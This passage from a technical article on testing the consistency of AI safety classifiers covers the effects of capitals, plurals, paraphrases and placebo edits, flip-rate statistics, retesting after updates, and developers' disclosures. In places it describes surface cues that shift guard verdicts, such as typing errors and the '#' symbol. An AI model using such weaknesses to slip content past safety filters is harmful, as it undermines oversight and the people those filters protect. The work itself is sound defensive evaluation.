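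A directional test works better than an invariance test for shouting, meaning text in all capitals. When a threat is rewritten in capitals, the developer allows the harassment score to rise and counts a failure only if the score falls. Capitals should still not change the verdict on a harmless message, such as a question about a printer.

Changing a singular to a plural can change a sentence's category even if both versions should be blocked. The policy that Markov and colleagues used at OpenAI classifies derogatory stereotypes about a group as hateful content and has a separate category for harassment of individuals. The Canadian pair may therefore appear consistent in a test that records only "blocked" or "allowed", while a test of the hate category would show a justified change. Plurals of objects, such as "knives", cause fewer problems.

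Labelers can judge more independently if they see each sentence alone and in random order, as the annotators in *MTTM* did, because someone who sees both versions side by side may copy the label from the original. The developer can then keep only the pairs with matching labels. But labelers disagree most about borderline messages, which are also the most likely to flip, so dropping these pairs lowers the measured flip rate. A developer should therefore report how many pairs they removed.

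### Rewriting by code, by a language model and by people

Code works well for changes that follow an exact rule, such as changing capitals, swapping letters or converting to a new data format. It costs almost nothing, and another developer can reproduce every variant. If the change is reversible, a program can also convert the variant back and compare it with the original, which is how Demirkiran and Ernstberger verified their Python and shell versions of agents' actions. In ordinary sentences, though, code can change the meaning without warning, as when lowercasing turns "Polish" into "polish".

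Developers can use a language model to write paraphrases, which no simple rule can produce, but they need to check its output. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had Gemini 3.8 Flash write up to nine candidate prose versions of each action. A program rejected any sentence that omitted a value from the original or added a phrase suggesting urgency or permission. Gemini 3.1 Pro then tried to recover the exact action from each of the 1,921 remaining sentences and succeeded with 1,745. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated this check on 600 of them.

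A total of 185 sentences were rejected by at least one judge. Claude Fable 5.1, also a language model, reviewed these more closely and accepted 183, repaired one and rejected one. Most of the judges' rejections had trivial causes, such as taking a final period to be part of a value. Automatically discarding every sentence that a judge rejected would therefore have removed almost a tenth of the variants, nearly all of them good by the closer review. However, the researchers accepted that review in place of one by people.

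Preferably, different models should write and judge the rewordings, and neither should be the model under test. Pinneri and Louizos used one small model for both steps, so it could misunderstand a text when rewording it and miss the error when judging the result. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write many of their variants and also tested Hermes 2, which they acknowledge may have introduced a bias.

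People are best at deciding whether a change matters under a particular policy, but they are slower and cost more. For *AEON*, three workers judged each of the 500 cases for a total of £300, or 60 pence per case. At that price, checking 20,000 variants would cost £12,000. It would be cheaper to have people check a random sample of all the variants, plus every variant that flipped the classifier's verdict. The random sample is needed because checking only the flips would miss any variant whose correct label changed but whose verdict did not, a classifier error that an invariance test counts as a success.

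### Counting flips after a placebo change

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 messages in capitals and 60 of the classifier's verdicts flip. For the same messages, 25 flip when the developer instead adds a trailing space. The raw pair flip rate is 6.0%, the placebo rate is 2.5%, and the excess is 3.5 percentage points.

The 6.0% is the share of people whose verdict would change if they wrote in capitals, whatever the reason. The 2.5% estimates how often the verdict changes when nothing important does. The remaining 3.5 points estimate the effect of the capitals themselves. If the 2.5% figure is high, the developer should deal with randomness or borderline scores before worrying about capitals.

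Subtraction is a slight simplification, because noise sometimes reverses a flip that the capitals caused. If capitals flip a share c of verdicts and noise independently flips a share q, the observed share is

c + q − 2cq

With an observed share of 0.06 and q = 0.025, c is about 0.037, or 3.7%. The difference from the 3.5-point excess is small here but grows as the noise increases. Sampling error matters more, since the 95% interval for the excess runs from about 1.7 to 5.3 points if the two counts are independent.

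Suppose that 45 of the 60 flips went from allowed to blocked and 15 from blocked to allowed. The share of messages blocked rises by (45 − 15) / 1,000, or 3.0 percentage points. A product's overall statistics would show this net change, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, asks whether chance could explain the imbalance between the two directions. If b messages become blocked and c become allowed (c now being a count), the statistic is

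(b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 15)² / 60 = 15

If flips were equally likely in both directions, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 15 about once in 9,000 tests. The developer can therefore be confident that capitals make this classifier stricter on messages like these. The test doesn't measure the size of the effect or correct for the placebo. If 20 of the 25 placebo flips had been to "blocked" and 5 to "allowed", the placebo alone would have raised the share of blocked messages by 1.5 percentage points, half the apparent effect of capitals.

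Placebo edits can shift a classifier's verdicts in one direction. In *ToolRosetta*, adding an unused tool definition raised Llama 4 Maverick's recall by 3.7 points before any action had changed. Adding a trailing space flipped Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts on 0% of one collection and 2.8% of another, so a placebo rate measured on one set of messages may not apply to the next.

Labels show which flips do harm. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 messages are harmless and 100 are harmful.

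| | Harmless (900) | Harmful (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly blocked | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Newly allowed | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Change in the share blocked | +3.1 points | +2.0 points | +3.0 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 15.1 | 0.5 | 15 |

The false-positive rate clearly rose. Recall went up by two points in the sample, but eight flips are too few to rule out chance. A developer needs more harmful messages to measure the change in recall, and enough in each category of harm to measure it by category. Even after zero flips in n independent pairs, the true flip rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 pairs and 0.3% for 1,000.

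All these calculations treat the messages as independent. If 50 of them come from one template, or from one agent's work on one task, they may all flip together and make the evidence look stronger than it is. Demirkiran and Ernstberger accounted for this with a bootstrap. A program randomly drew whole sequences of agents' steps, with repetition, and recalculated the result from each of 1,000 such draws. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. They also chose their items and calculations before running any of the altered versions, so they could not pick the most striking comparison afterward.

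### Repeating the test after an update

A developer who relies on another company's classifier may not know when it has changed. Like OpenAI, Amazon Web Services keeps updating the models behind its filters. Its page *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says these updates apply automatically and recommends that customers keep testing the filters.

Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations suited to the product and running them whenever the model, the prompt or the setting where people use the product changes. The developer then watches for changes in the failure rate. Some false alarms are tolerable for this purpose because the same faulty variants appear in every run.

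Reusing the same pairs makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the 60 flips in the invented example become 80 after an update. If the two counts came from separate samples of 1,000 pairs, the difference could be chance. With the same pairs, the developer can see that 45 of the old flips remain, 15 have disappeared and 35 are new. McNemar's statistic is then (35 − 15)² / 50 = 8, which is good evidence that the update made the classifier less consistent.

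Such tests can be cheap. The main comparison in *ToolRosetta* used about 1,900 actions, each in several versions, and cost roughly $200 for the guards hosted by companies and $32 for the three that the researchers ran themselves. The main risk of reusing pairs is that someone will train the classifier on them. A low flip rate may then mean only that the classifier has memorized the test, which developers could detect with a second set of pairs that nobody uses for training.

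### What developers disclose

Markov and colleagues describe how OpenAI looked for surface cues in an early moderation classifier. A program deleted tokens from training texts until the harm score fell below 0.8. This shortened the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16, leaving the words the classifier needed for a confident score. The researchers compared these words with other services' results and with keyword lists, and estimated that about 97% of them were unsafe.

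They read the remaining 3% and found that periods contributed to some scores. Some texts had hardly shrunk, which suggested that the classifier had memorized them. It also handled typing errors badly. In a related case, the classifier sometimes labeled the bare phrase "all immigrants" hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful.

OpenAI's staff also looked for weaknesses by hand before each release. They found that the "#" symbol raised hate scores, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. To correct such errors, they wrote templates that paired the same negative description with either a group of people or an object, so that neither the description nor the group's name was enough to predict the label. After they added 69,000 synthetic examples, the average AUPRC for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC summarizes precision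 and recall over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Deleting tokens gives useful evidence about what the classifier had learned, but it doesn't measure invariance. It finds words that are enough to trigger a high score. A classifier that reacts to every alarming word, even when it is used innocently, would do well on the 97% measure and still block many harmless messages. The paper describes the weakness on typing errors in prose, and its performance tables give AUPRC, so readers can't tell how many verdicts a typing error would change.

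OpenAI's more recent *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two guard models that read a developer's own policy. It has sections on classification performance, performance in several languages, and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. According to TechInformed, the models beat OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking on an internal test of accuracy across multiple policies. Like recall, accuracy only loosely limits the pair flip rate. A model with 90% accuracy on both originals and variants could still flip on as many as 20% of pairs.

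Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI rewarded consistent judgments when it trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind the gpt-oss-safeguard models. This is a training aim, not a test result. "Consistent" could also mean that the tool applies a policy evenly to different cases, rather than that it gives the same judgment however a message is written.

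AWS claims in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) to offer better detection of harmful content that contains typographical errors, and support for up to 60 languages. A customer who wants to rely on this needs to know how much typing errors reduce recall and whether they also cause false blocks.

The next table compares what several developers and researchers chose to measure.

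| Work | Main measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues | AUPRC | Accuracy |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard report | Accuracy across several policies | Accuracy |
| Anthropic's study of self-assessment | Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | Accuracy |
| *LionGuard 2* | F1 on original and noisy text | Accuracy before and after a change |
| Qu and colleagues, on PerspectiveVision | Correct verdicts kept after faint noise | Consistency, for verdicts that were right |
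| Pinneri and Louizos | Set flip rate before and after training | Consistency |

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure accuracy in these documents, while the flip rates come from researchers who retrained or tested other companies' models. Developers are understandably cautious about publishing a list of changes that make a filter miss harmful content, because it would help people evade the filter. That argument is much weaker for false blocks, since a company could publish how often capitals or typing errors make its filter block harmless messages without showing anyone how to get a harmful one through.

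Outsiders can also turn a developer's claims into tests. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using the safety claims in a model's documentation to decide which prompts to send and whether the model should refuse them. If a filter is documented as handling typing errors, a tester following this approach would send it misspelled copies of both harmful and harmless messages. To make the results comparable, the tester would need to publish the number of pairs, the placebo flips, the newly blocked and newly allowed messages in each category, and the test date.
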